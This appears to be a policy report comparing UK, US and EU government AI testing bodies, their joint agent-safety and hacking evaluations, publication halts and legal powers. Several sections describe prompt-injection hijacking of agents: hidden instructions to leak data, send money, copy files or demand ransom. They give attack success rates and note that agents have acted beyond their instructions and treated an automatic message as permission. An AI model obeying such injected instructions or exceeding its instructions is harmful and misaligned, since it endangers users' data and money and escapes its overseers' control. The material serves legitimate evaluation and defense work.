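The languages were English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were innocent but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. The tools were simulated.

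To pass, an agent had to refuse the harmful requests, ignore the hidden instructions and complete the innocent tasks safely or ask for clarification. Human markers gave the official result. Two other models, C and D, also marked the work so the researchers could see how far automatic marking could be trusted.

Model A passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B averaged 23%, ranging from about 14% to 35%. These poor results only partly reflect how dangerous the models were, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or couldn't use the tools. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English went wrong in execution.

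The Farsi results show that a pass rate can be misleading. When the user's request was innocent, Model B did better in Farsi than in English, even if there was a hidden instruction. The Canadian team, which marked the Farsi work, suspected that the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi rather than more careful. The translated tools also failed frequently, so agents that began a harmful task in Farsi often completed only part of it. The team therefore expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

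Translation caused other problems. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the tool that had to recognise it, the agent would fail because the names didn't match.

The samples were also small. Model A passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. Treating these as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about −1 to +21 points for the gap, so the difference could be due to chance. Comparing the two versions of each task directly might narrow the interval but would not remove the translation errors. The French team reported Model A's English pass rate as 60%, perhaps because it handled unmarkable tasks differently.

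The choice of judge also affected the results. Model C disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model D on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient. In one task, they judged a user's request to move money out of stolen accounts to be innocent. But in Mandarin, both were stricter than the humans. An institute that relied on either model could easily have mistaken a difference in judging for a difference in safety.

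Human marking takes a lot of time, though. Testing two agents in nine languages produced about 2,800 records to read. At five minutes each, one person would need roughly 234 hours, or six weeks of full-time work, not counting the time to translate tasks or check other markers' decisions.

#### Hacking tests with different settings

For the hacking tests, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the models, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The agents had to find a hidden piece of text by solving security puzzles. They did much better on the Intercode benchmark than on the Cybench benchmark. In one set of baseline runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode tasks and 10.5% of the Cybench tasks, and Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. The choice of benchmark therefore affected the score far more than the choice of model.

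The teams then changed one setting at a time. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was the most revealing. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried a much wider variety of commands on Intercode, but its average score fell by 39%. Model F hardly changed.

It would be easy to conclude that Model F was the more robust model. But the teams had also given Model F two settings that limited it to the likelier words, and had left Model E almost unrestricted. Seah and colleagues thought this might explain the difference. (Their closing list of findings swaps the two models, which shows how easily such a result can go wrong on its way to a reader.)

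Some failures came from broken tests. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agents could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser, and both models failed every time. A keyword search found signs of faults like these in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. These figures are rough, because a keyword can appear in an attempt that failed for another reason, and a better model might have found a way around the fault.

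Other settings mattered less than the teams expected. Doubling Model E's limit of 2.5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, even though the model had reached that limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench. More capable models may make better use of extra tokens, so evaluators should recheck the limit for each new model.

Removing the agents' tool for running Python code did not stop them either, because they ran Python through the command line instead. It did make them use far more tokens.

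On about half of the Intercode tasks, each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so repeating the tasks was worthwhile. Five attempts gave nearly as precise an estimate as ten. The main fraud and leak results are less reliable because each agent tried each task only once.

### What a small institute gains

Joint tests let countries contribute without building everything themselves. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and supplied expertise in Kiswahili, while Singapore ran the agents and sent out marking sheets that calculated the scores. Australia ran hacking tests in 2025, although its AI Safety Institute was still being set up in May 2026, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Australia already had researchers who could do the work, but ready-made tasks and software must have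 made it easier to start.

Two institutes can both use Inspect and still get different scores because of a temperature setting, a translated name or a lenient judge. To get comparable results, they need to share their full settings and records as well as the program. The exercise was probably most useful for finding these problems while the results had no consequences for any developer.

Britain or Singapore could not take back a copy of an open-source tool, which reduces the risk of relying on another country's software. But an institute with few engineers would depend on foreign developers to fix the tool. It could also adopt those developers' choices without noticing, such as the automatic message that GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated as permission.

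Test questions are harder to share than software because they reflect local laws and customs. IMDA recommends an existing benchmark for content that is harmful or illegal in a Western context, but is developing separate ones for Singapore and South-East Asia. A small institute could borrow the framework and spend its time on questions that foreigners are unlikely to write well. Kenya's contribution to the joint exercise was a small example of this.

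Depending on others for access to models is much more serious. An institute can download Inspect in minutes, but not an unreleased frontier model. After UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Countries without similar access have to rely on what Britain and the United States choose to tell them.

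Britain's agreements with other governments deal mainly with this sort of knowledge. Under a memorandum of 25 May 2026, Britain and Australia plan to do joint research and share information about new AI capabilities. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the two institutes may exchange staff. Britain and Germany agreed the same year to align research priorities and share good practice in evaluation, according to the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*.

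Neither government's account of the Australian agreement mentions a software tool, nor does the German statement. This is unsurprising, since anyone can use Inspect without a treaty. Governments need formal agreements to share what is not publicly available, including early findings and the time of experienced staff. Germany is only now creating its own institute, so a few months working beside British evaluators could be more useful to it than the code.

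## The American centre, which published evaluations and then stopped

The United States was the international network's first chair. Its testing centre released evaluations and test code, some of which the British used. By November 2026 the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Readers can compare its work before and after the stop, though much else changed in the same year.

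### Three names in three years

The US AI Safety Institute opened under President Biden as part of NIST, the standards agency inside the Department of Commerce. Companies voluntarily gave it models to test, and it drafted guidance to help developers measure and reduce risks. It also set up a taskforce with experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, among others, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

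In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped "safety", and competition with China became a larger part of the centre's work. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It also had to assess how widely people were adopting foreign AI and whether it exposed them to foreign influence. Much of the earlier work continued, including tests of American models, and the taskforce was still growing in May 2026.

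By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and NIST's general AI web page, which dates from 2017, is now also titled *Super intelligence*. The new name does not seem to have brought a new mission. Who the centre's staff answered to also changed that autumn, and this was more important than the new name.

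NIST routinely publishes its work. A measurement method is useful to others only if they can repeat it and get the same result, so the agency publishes reference data, supplies standard samples that laboratories use to check their instruments, and runs a public database of software vulnerabilities. Following the centre's advice is voluntary, so the centre also has to persuade companies that its methods work, which is hard if the methods are secret.

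### Testing whether agents can be hijacked

In January 2025, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute, its staff studied how easily an attacker could take over an agent by hiding instructions in something the agent reads. Agents are vulnerable because they receive their instructions and the material they are working on as a single input. The fraud and data-leak tasks that Singapore later ran for the network involved the same kind of attack.

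CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments based on AgentDojo, an open-source test by researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. AgentDojo simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task comes across data that contains an attack, which succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. Staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo, connecting it to Inspect and adding more serious attacks, such as getting the agent to run a malicious program, copy all of a user's cloud files or send personalised phishing emails.

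They ran the tests on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks better than most models. The strongest of those attacks worked 11% of the time. Testers from the centre and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random sample of the office tasks, and tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack worked 81% of the time, and the new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings. Resisting old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model could resist an attacker who had studied it.

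Testing an attack only once can also understate the danger. Across five of the attacker's tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. One of these tasks was to copy a user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. If every task had had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded on all of them, so the model must have resisted some attacks nearly every time. Even those attacks can matter, because one that works on 3% of independent attempts has about a 53% chance of working at least once in 25.

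The centre released its code as *AgentDojo-Inspect*, and the British library of ready-made tests now includes the American extension of *AgentDojo*. The test combined an academic project, a British framework and a few days of American engineering, and anyone could run it. This is good evidence that sharing code saved work, and it took the centre very little effort.

The work also led to a larger project with UK AISI, several developers and Gray Swan, a company that hosts hacking competitions. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. The centre helped plan the analysis and was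 to receive the competition's data, including the participants' strategies. Outside researchers had more reason to work with a body that would put its name to a paper, although the centre might have been able to obtain the data privately.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek

The centre's best-known report came out on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and others were private tests that the centre had built with universities and other agencies. These were the main findings:

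| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1 |
| Cost at similar performance | One American model cost 35% less than V3.1, on average over 13 benchmarks |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, the American models with 8% |
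| Chinese official narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones |

Lutnick said that the report showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His remarks made the whole evaluation easy to read as advertising, and some of its comparisons favour the American side.

The cost comparison is the weakest. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* pointed out that the comparison set DeepSeek's V3.1 against a smaller American model. That is fair for a buyer who only wants a certain level of performance at the lowest price, but it doesn't justify the general claim that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones.

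The jailbreaking result depends on how people use the model. Ticong noted in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) that the centre tested downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, not DeepSeek's online service. A developer's service can include extra filters that a downloaded copy lacks. The 94% is therefore a reasonable warning to a company that plans to run the model on its own computers, but someone using DeepSeek's app might see a different rate. In a later report on another Chinese model, the centre acknowledged that tests through the developers' services might give different results, especially on security.

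For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, the centre committed to a set of benchmarks before it saw the results (CAISI, 2026). This more directly addresses any suspicion that it chose benchmarks American models would win. It found V4 to be about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and reported made the gap appear to be two months.

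To work out the gap, the centre borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

so a model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The centre estimated all the abilities and difficulties together from the test results, then put the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points is about 14 times the odds, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

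A single score for ability leaves out large differences between subjects. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, for example, but scored 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, which tests translating software from one programming language to another. The centre weighted five subjects equally, so a user who cared mostly about mathematics would see a much smaller gap. PortBench is also private, so outsiders can't check whether it is a good test.

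V4 cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, with the difference ranging from 53% less to 41% more. The centre published this seven months after Lutnick had celebrated the opposite finding about an older model. This is the most reassuring result, because it shows that staff could evidently still report findings their minister might not like. There is no sign, though, that criticism of the first report had led them to change their methods.

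The choice of subject may be a larger source of bias. The evaluations that the centre published under the name CAISI were mainly of Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. The AI Action Plan required this, but as a result the public learned much more about DeepSeek's faults than about what the centre had found in unreleased models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### How publication stopped

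The centre's leadership was unstable before anyone restricted its reports. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* linked this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became the centre's acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

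Around April, Lutnick also invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The centre's workload was also growing. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department later removed the description of these agreements from its website without explanation.

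On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. It also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring the models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

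A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. The newspaper's unnamed sources attributed the pause to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. That concern is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but a much weaker reason to withhold overall scores or a finding that a model is easy to hijack. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

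#### Reports after the directive

CAISI kept publishing for a time after the news of the directive. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company, is dated 8 July on the cover but gives the company's market value on 17 July, so it must have come out at least five weeks after the news. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI also appeared in July.

Both reports were about Chinese models, so officials may have made an exception for work that the AI Action Plan required. But the GLM-5.2 report also gave scores for American models. In a test of exploiting flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 captured 21% of the possible targets, GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%. The directive either allowed such comparisons or was not yet in full force.

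By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, in a story ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). These dates suggest that officials ordered a pause by early June and that publication ended some time after mid-July. No public order gives an exact date or specifies when the pause will end.

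#### Testing behind closed doors

Testing seems to have continued, at least at first. The Wall Street Journal's sources expected the centre to keep evaluating models and sharing results inside government. In July two people familiar with its work told Transformer that testing and research were continuing as before. The GLM-5.2 report supports their account, because the centre had tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, which requires the developers' cooperation. In October the centre was still part of the government's plans for testing models before release, but there is no public count of how many it has tested since.

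The evidence about who controls the work comes mostly from anonymous officials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported on 12 October that three senior members of the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

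Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The administration also declined to give a nonprofit key documents on its voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement it made in September after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

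Ted Budd, a Republican senator, was among those asking for publication to resume. In a letter of 30 June, described in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He accepted that the National Security Agency should work on serious security risks, but wanted the centre to work alongside it and publish what it could. This division is sensible, since the same government can keep a cyber test secret and publish a report on hijacking.

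### NIST's separate testing programme

NIST itself continued to announce work on AI. On 27 July 2026, a week after news of Fall's resignation, it presented the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

NIST assigned its new programme of sequestered testing to its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which is separate from the centre. The programme tests researchers' systems on data kept apart from them, which should stop the questions from leaking into training data, but its general performance scores can't replace the centre's reports on hijacking, cyber-attacks or safeguards. The programme shows that NIST could still launch public work on AI evaluation in the summer of 2026, so the restriction applied to the centre and not to the whole agency.

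### What the stop can show

The centre's last reports show no sign that its methods were out of date. For GLM-5.2, the centre used an automated system that searched for new attacks on each model, as its own hijacking study had recommended 18 months earlier. None of 31 public attacks hijacked the model, but the automated search found weaknesses that those attacks had missed. If publishing keeps government staff up to date, the centre's methods should have started to become outdated after it stopped. But a few months is too short a time for them to become obsolete, and if they do, outsiders will have no new reports from which to tell.

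The directive's effect on staff is just as hard to isolate. The Associated Press mentioned departures but gave no number, and the leadership problems began before the directive. Researchers might also leave because of the politics, the workload or better pay elsewhere. Paul Christiano, the centre's best-known researcher, was still there in July, a month after the directive.

NIST's own records could provide a better comparison. Scientists in its other divisions work for the same agency under the same president, and many can still publish. If the centre's researchers began to leave at a much higher rate than those scientists after June 2026, the loss of publication would be a more plausible cause. That wouldn't prove it, because AI companies are more eager to hire people who test frontier models than people who calibrate instruments.

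The centre had much less money than UK AISI both before and after it stopped publishing evaluations. It gets $10 million a year from Congress, which the Associated Press estimated is about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer also counted a loan, for a total of about $15 million in 2026, and reported that UK AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. If UK AISI has about 200 people, the American centre has fewer than 70.

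This difference could explain why developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. The publication ban was too recent to be the cause, as it had been in place for only a few weeks when Transformer made the comparison.

There is little sign that ending publication gave the centre more influence inside government either. Its staff appear to have tested Mythos days before the Commerce Department restricted access to the model, but Transformer found that the decision came mainly from a contest among the president's advisers. If the centre kept testing as before and only stopped writing up the results for the public, the pause also freed little time.

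Stopping publication has most clearly hurt the centre's credibility. When the centre published, readers could spot the weak cost comparison in its first DeepSeek report. Now nobody outside government can tell whether officials have softened a finding. The centre may be doing excellent work, but neither its critics nor companies deciding which model to trust can check.

It was easy to stop the centre from publishing because its instruction to publish came from a presidential plan, not a law. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make it harder for a later administration to abolish the centre, but the reports could still be stopped unless the law also required the centre to publish them.

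## Research without legal powers in Britain, legal powers in the European Union

Officials ordered the American centre to stop its reports. UK AISI can still publish, but it has no legal right to see the models it tests, and in September 2026 the White House interrupted its access with a request to two companies. The EU AI Office can demand access and fine a company that refuses, although it probably has fewer technical specialists and pays contractors for part of its testing. Some critics of the British approach think research has replaced regulation, and the European approach gives some idea of what regulation would look like.

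### The law Britain promised

UK AISI's access to unreleased models began as a political agreement. According to Wired-Gov, Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons science committee, said developers had agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to submit new models for testing. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that by May 2024 the committee had found that the institute could not get access to some developers' models. The committee asked the next government to name the companies that refused.

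Labour won the election that July, after promising in its manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an independent public body. Putting the institute on a statutory footing would have made it harder for a minister to change its purpose, as Kyle did three months later.

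The government then postponed the bill. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers planned to give the institute binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), answering for the government in *AI Security Institute*, described the institute's research and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". For example, a medical regulator would check a diagnostic tool, and a financial regulator would check a lending system. This works for many products, but it leaves no regulator in charge of the general-purpose model those products are built on.

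Pressure for a law grew in the summer of 2026, after agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI acted beyond their instructions. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, asked in a letter on 4 September whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told another committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

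Narayan said at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer, thought the copyright claim overstated the law, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Narayan's argument is also irrelevant to UK AISI, which mostly tests models that companies trained in other countries.

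### Seventeen days of interrupted access

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026) quoted a blunter explanation, "Because they're American companies", in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

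The White House later withdrew the request. The Straits Times, citing a Telegraph story of 11 October, reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) that American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, wrote that the interruption lasted 17 days and concluded that the institute could no longer take its access for granted.

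Seventeen days is a long time in pre-release testing. If a company gives the American government the full 30 days of early access requested in President Trump's June order, and the American review takes 20 days, British testers who have to wait for the review will have 10 days left. If the review takes all 30 days, they will have none. UK AISI could still test the public version, but by then attackers could use any weakness it found.

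Outsiders cannot tell how much testing the institute lost, because they do not know which models the companies held back. OpenAI evidently continued to cooperate. The institute published its cyber tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, although this doesn't show whether it received the model before release.

A British law might not have prevented the interruption. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a company that wanted British customers would eventually have to agree. But the company could obey the White House first and release its model in Britain later. A legal power to demand access is much less useful when the company's own government objects than when only the company is reluctant.

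But it might have helped with an earlier refusal. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

### A committee's praise and its ten gaps

On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth*. The committee called UK AISI an internationally recognised centre of expertise and its work "invaluable". It also said that the institute "is not a regulator" and that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

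The MPs listed ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to access models. They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that UK AISI will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Even full access would not solve the last problem. If the institute found that a model could help someone attack a power station, but the developer thought its safeguards were good enough, the developer would still decide whether to release it.

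Another gap is independent verification of companies' safety claims, which requires more than access to the model. For instance, questioning a chatbot can't confirm a developer's claim that it monitors the AI agents it uses internally. The evidence may also be confidential. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

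The committee said that access to talent and voluntary cooperation had made the institute's work possible, and it wanted the government to protect both. It argued that the government cannot manage AI safety without assembling people with the right skills. A legal power would not supply those people, and an official who ordered a company to hand over thousands of pages of test results would still need someone who could judge whether the tests were any good.

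The MPs made recommendations on every gap and thought Britain might need several kinds of measure together, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention. They acknowledged that American and Chinese companies, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. This is a good reason to want a convention, though agreeing one would take much longer than passing a British law.

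#### The directors' letter

On 29 November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. In the passages that Burnham read to MPs the next day, they warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They stressed that they were uncertain, but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. In another passage, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, they wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques could make more capable systems safe.

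Burnham responded with four principles, including that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. He suggested they might work inside the companies. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he also set up a Cabinet committee on AI and directed UK AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. But he only asked the companies to be transparent, and although he offered them the institute's help with evaluating their models, the government announced no power to make them accept it.

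The letter clearly influenced the government, since the prime minister quoted it to explain why he was starting "a new conversation about AI". It may have been persuasive partly because the staff of those who wrote it had spent three years testing models. The letter could have persuaded him in private, but publishing it gave MPs and other governments the same warning.

### How the European law works

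The European Union, by contrast, passed a law, the AI Act, in 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations as

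6 × parameters × training tokens

so a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or just over 10²⁵. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add smaller models that it considers risky enough. Developers in this group must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

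If the AI Office suspects a problem, it can demand documents and information from the developer. It can then evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. For the evaluation, it can require access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. Depending on what it finds, the Commission can require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

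A company that breaks the rules or refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

| | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None in legislation | The AI Act |
| Access to models | Companies agree to give it | The office can demand it |
| Penalty for refusing | None | A fine |
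| Response to a dangerous result | Warn the developer and ministers | Require changes or withdrawal from the market |
| People who run the tests | Mostly its own staff | Its own staff and contractors |
| Main publications | Research, tests of models, software | Guidance on the law |

The AI Act mainly covers models already on the EU market, so the AI Office's power over a model before release is much less certain. A voluntary code of practice fills part of this gap. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to send the office a report on a model's risks by the time they release it, though a report is no substitute for testing the model. When voluntary access works in Britain, UK AISI can find a dangerous ability before the AI Office has a clear right to examine the model.

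#### Staff, contractors and advisers

In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. These include lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators, so the number who can test a model must be much smaller. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and a narrower job, since the AI Office also promotes the use of AI in Europe and helps national authorities apply the rest of the Act.

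The office therefore buys expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for six contracts worth about €9 million in total, roughly an eighth of what UK AISI spends in a year. Five covered particular dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and wider harms to society. The contractors would model how the harm might happen and develop tests for it. The sixth was for software to evaluate agents. Inspect already does this, though a contractor could build on it instead of starting again.

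Buying tests is quicker than hiring a hundred researchers and lets the office change suppliers when its needs change. But its staff still have to judge the contractors' work. Someone who has never run an agent in a sandbox may not think to ask whether the agent failed because the task was too hard or because a file was misnamed. When a contract ends, much of the practical knowledge leaves with the contractor.

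Besides the contractors, a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers, advises the office on test methods and on which models pose systemic risks. It can also send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which can lead to an evaluation. This gives outside researchers an official way to prompt an investigation, which they don't have in Britain.

Most of the AI Office's own publications explain how to comply with the law. They include guidelines on which models the rules cover and a template for describing training data. Independent experts drafted the code of practice. The office does some technical work, such as running hacking tests for the international network in 2025, but the Commission's AI research comes more often from its science service, the Joint Research Centre. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, so a finding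 that UK AISI could publish with a company's agreement might stay confidential in the EU.

The enforcement powers were only four months old at the beginning of December 2026. They are an example of what a regulator can be allowed to do, but there was still very little evidence of how well this regulator would use them.

### Whether research displaces regulation

People who say that research displaces regulation may mean that it uses up staff time, that it gives politicians an excuse to delay laws, or that it makes officials reluctant to upset the companies they study. The evidence differs for each of these claims.

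#### Staff time

It is fairer to complain that Britain could have spent UK AISI's money on regulators than that its researchers are neglecting regulatory duties, since the institute has no licences to grant or legal deadlines to meet. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described a "patchy and confused" legal landscape in which many regulators deal with some of the harms and no single body coordinates them. Its examples included the use of software to profile prisoners and discipline workers. UK AISI's work on cyber-attacks and biological weapons does little to help these prisoners and workers.

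If the government moved the institute's budget to regulators, its staff would not necessarily follow. Many of them gave up much higher pay to study unreleased models, and some would probably have stayed at AI companies if the government had offered them jobs inspecting recruitment software instead. A minister who wanted better protection for workers could also pay for that without closing the institute.

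There is slight evidence that UK AISI has neglected one public duty, answering to Parliament. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), as Byrne's committee was then called, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that its July request for a meeting was confirmed only that week. Research may not have contributed to the delay, because the institute spent much of that period dealing with its testing incident.

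Research has also saved officials some work by providing the figures ministers need to explain why AI policy is urgent. On the same day as the complaint, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs that, according to the institute's published tests, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete was doubling every five months. That is more than a fivefold increase in a year.

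The best answer to the complaint about staff time is that an AI regulator would need many of the same people. The AI Office has the legal powers that UK AISI lacks but still has to pay outsiders to design tests. If Parliament gave UK AISI similar powers, the researchers who now write papers could judge the companies' evidence. The complaint would then become more serious, because the researchers would have to finish reviews as well as papers.

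#### A reason to delay

There is better evidence that research helps politicians put off laws. British ministers often answer questions about binding rules by describing the institute, as Lloyd did in 2025. In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that most systems should be regulated at the point of use and that UK AISI's role was to build evidence to inform the government's decisions. In another exchange, recorded by Westminster Brief, he listed the institute first among three government measures to ensure that companies develop AI responsibly.

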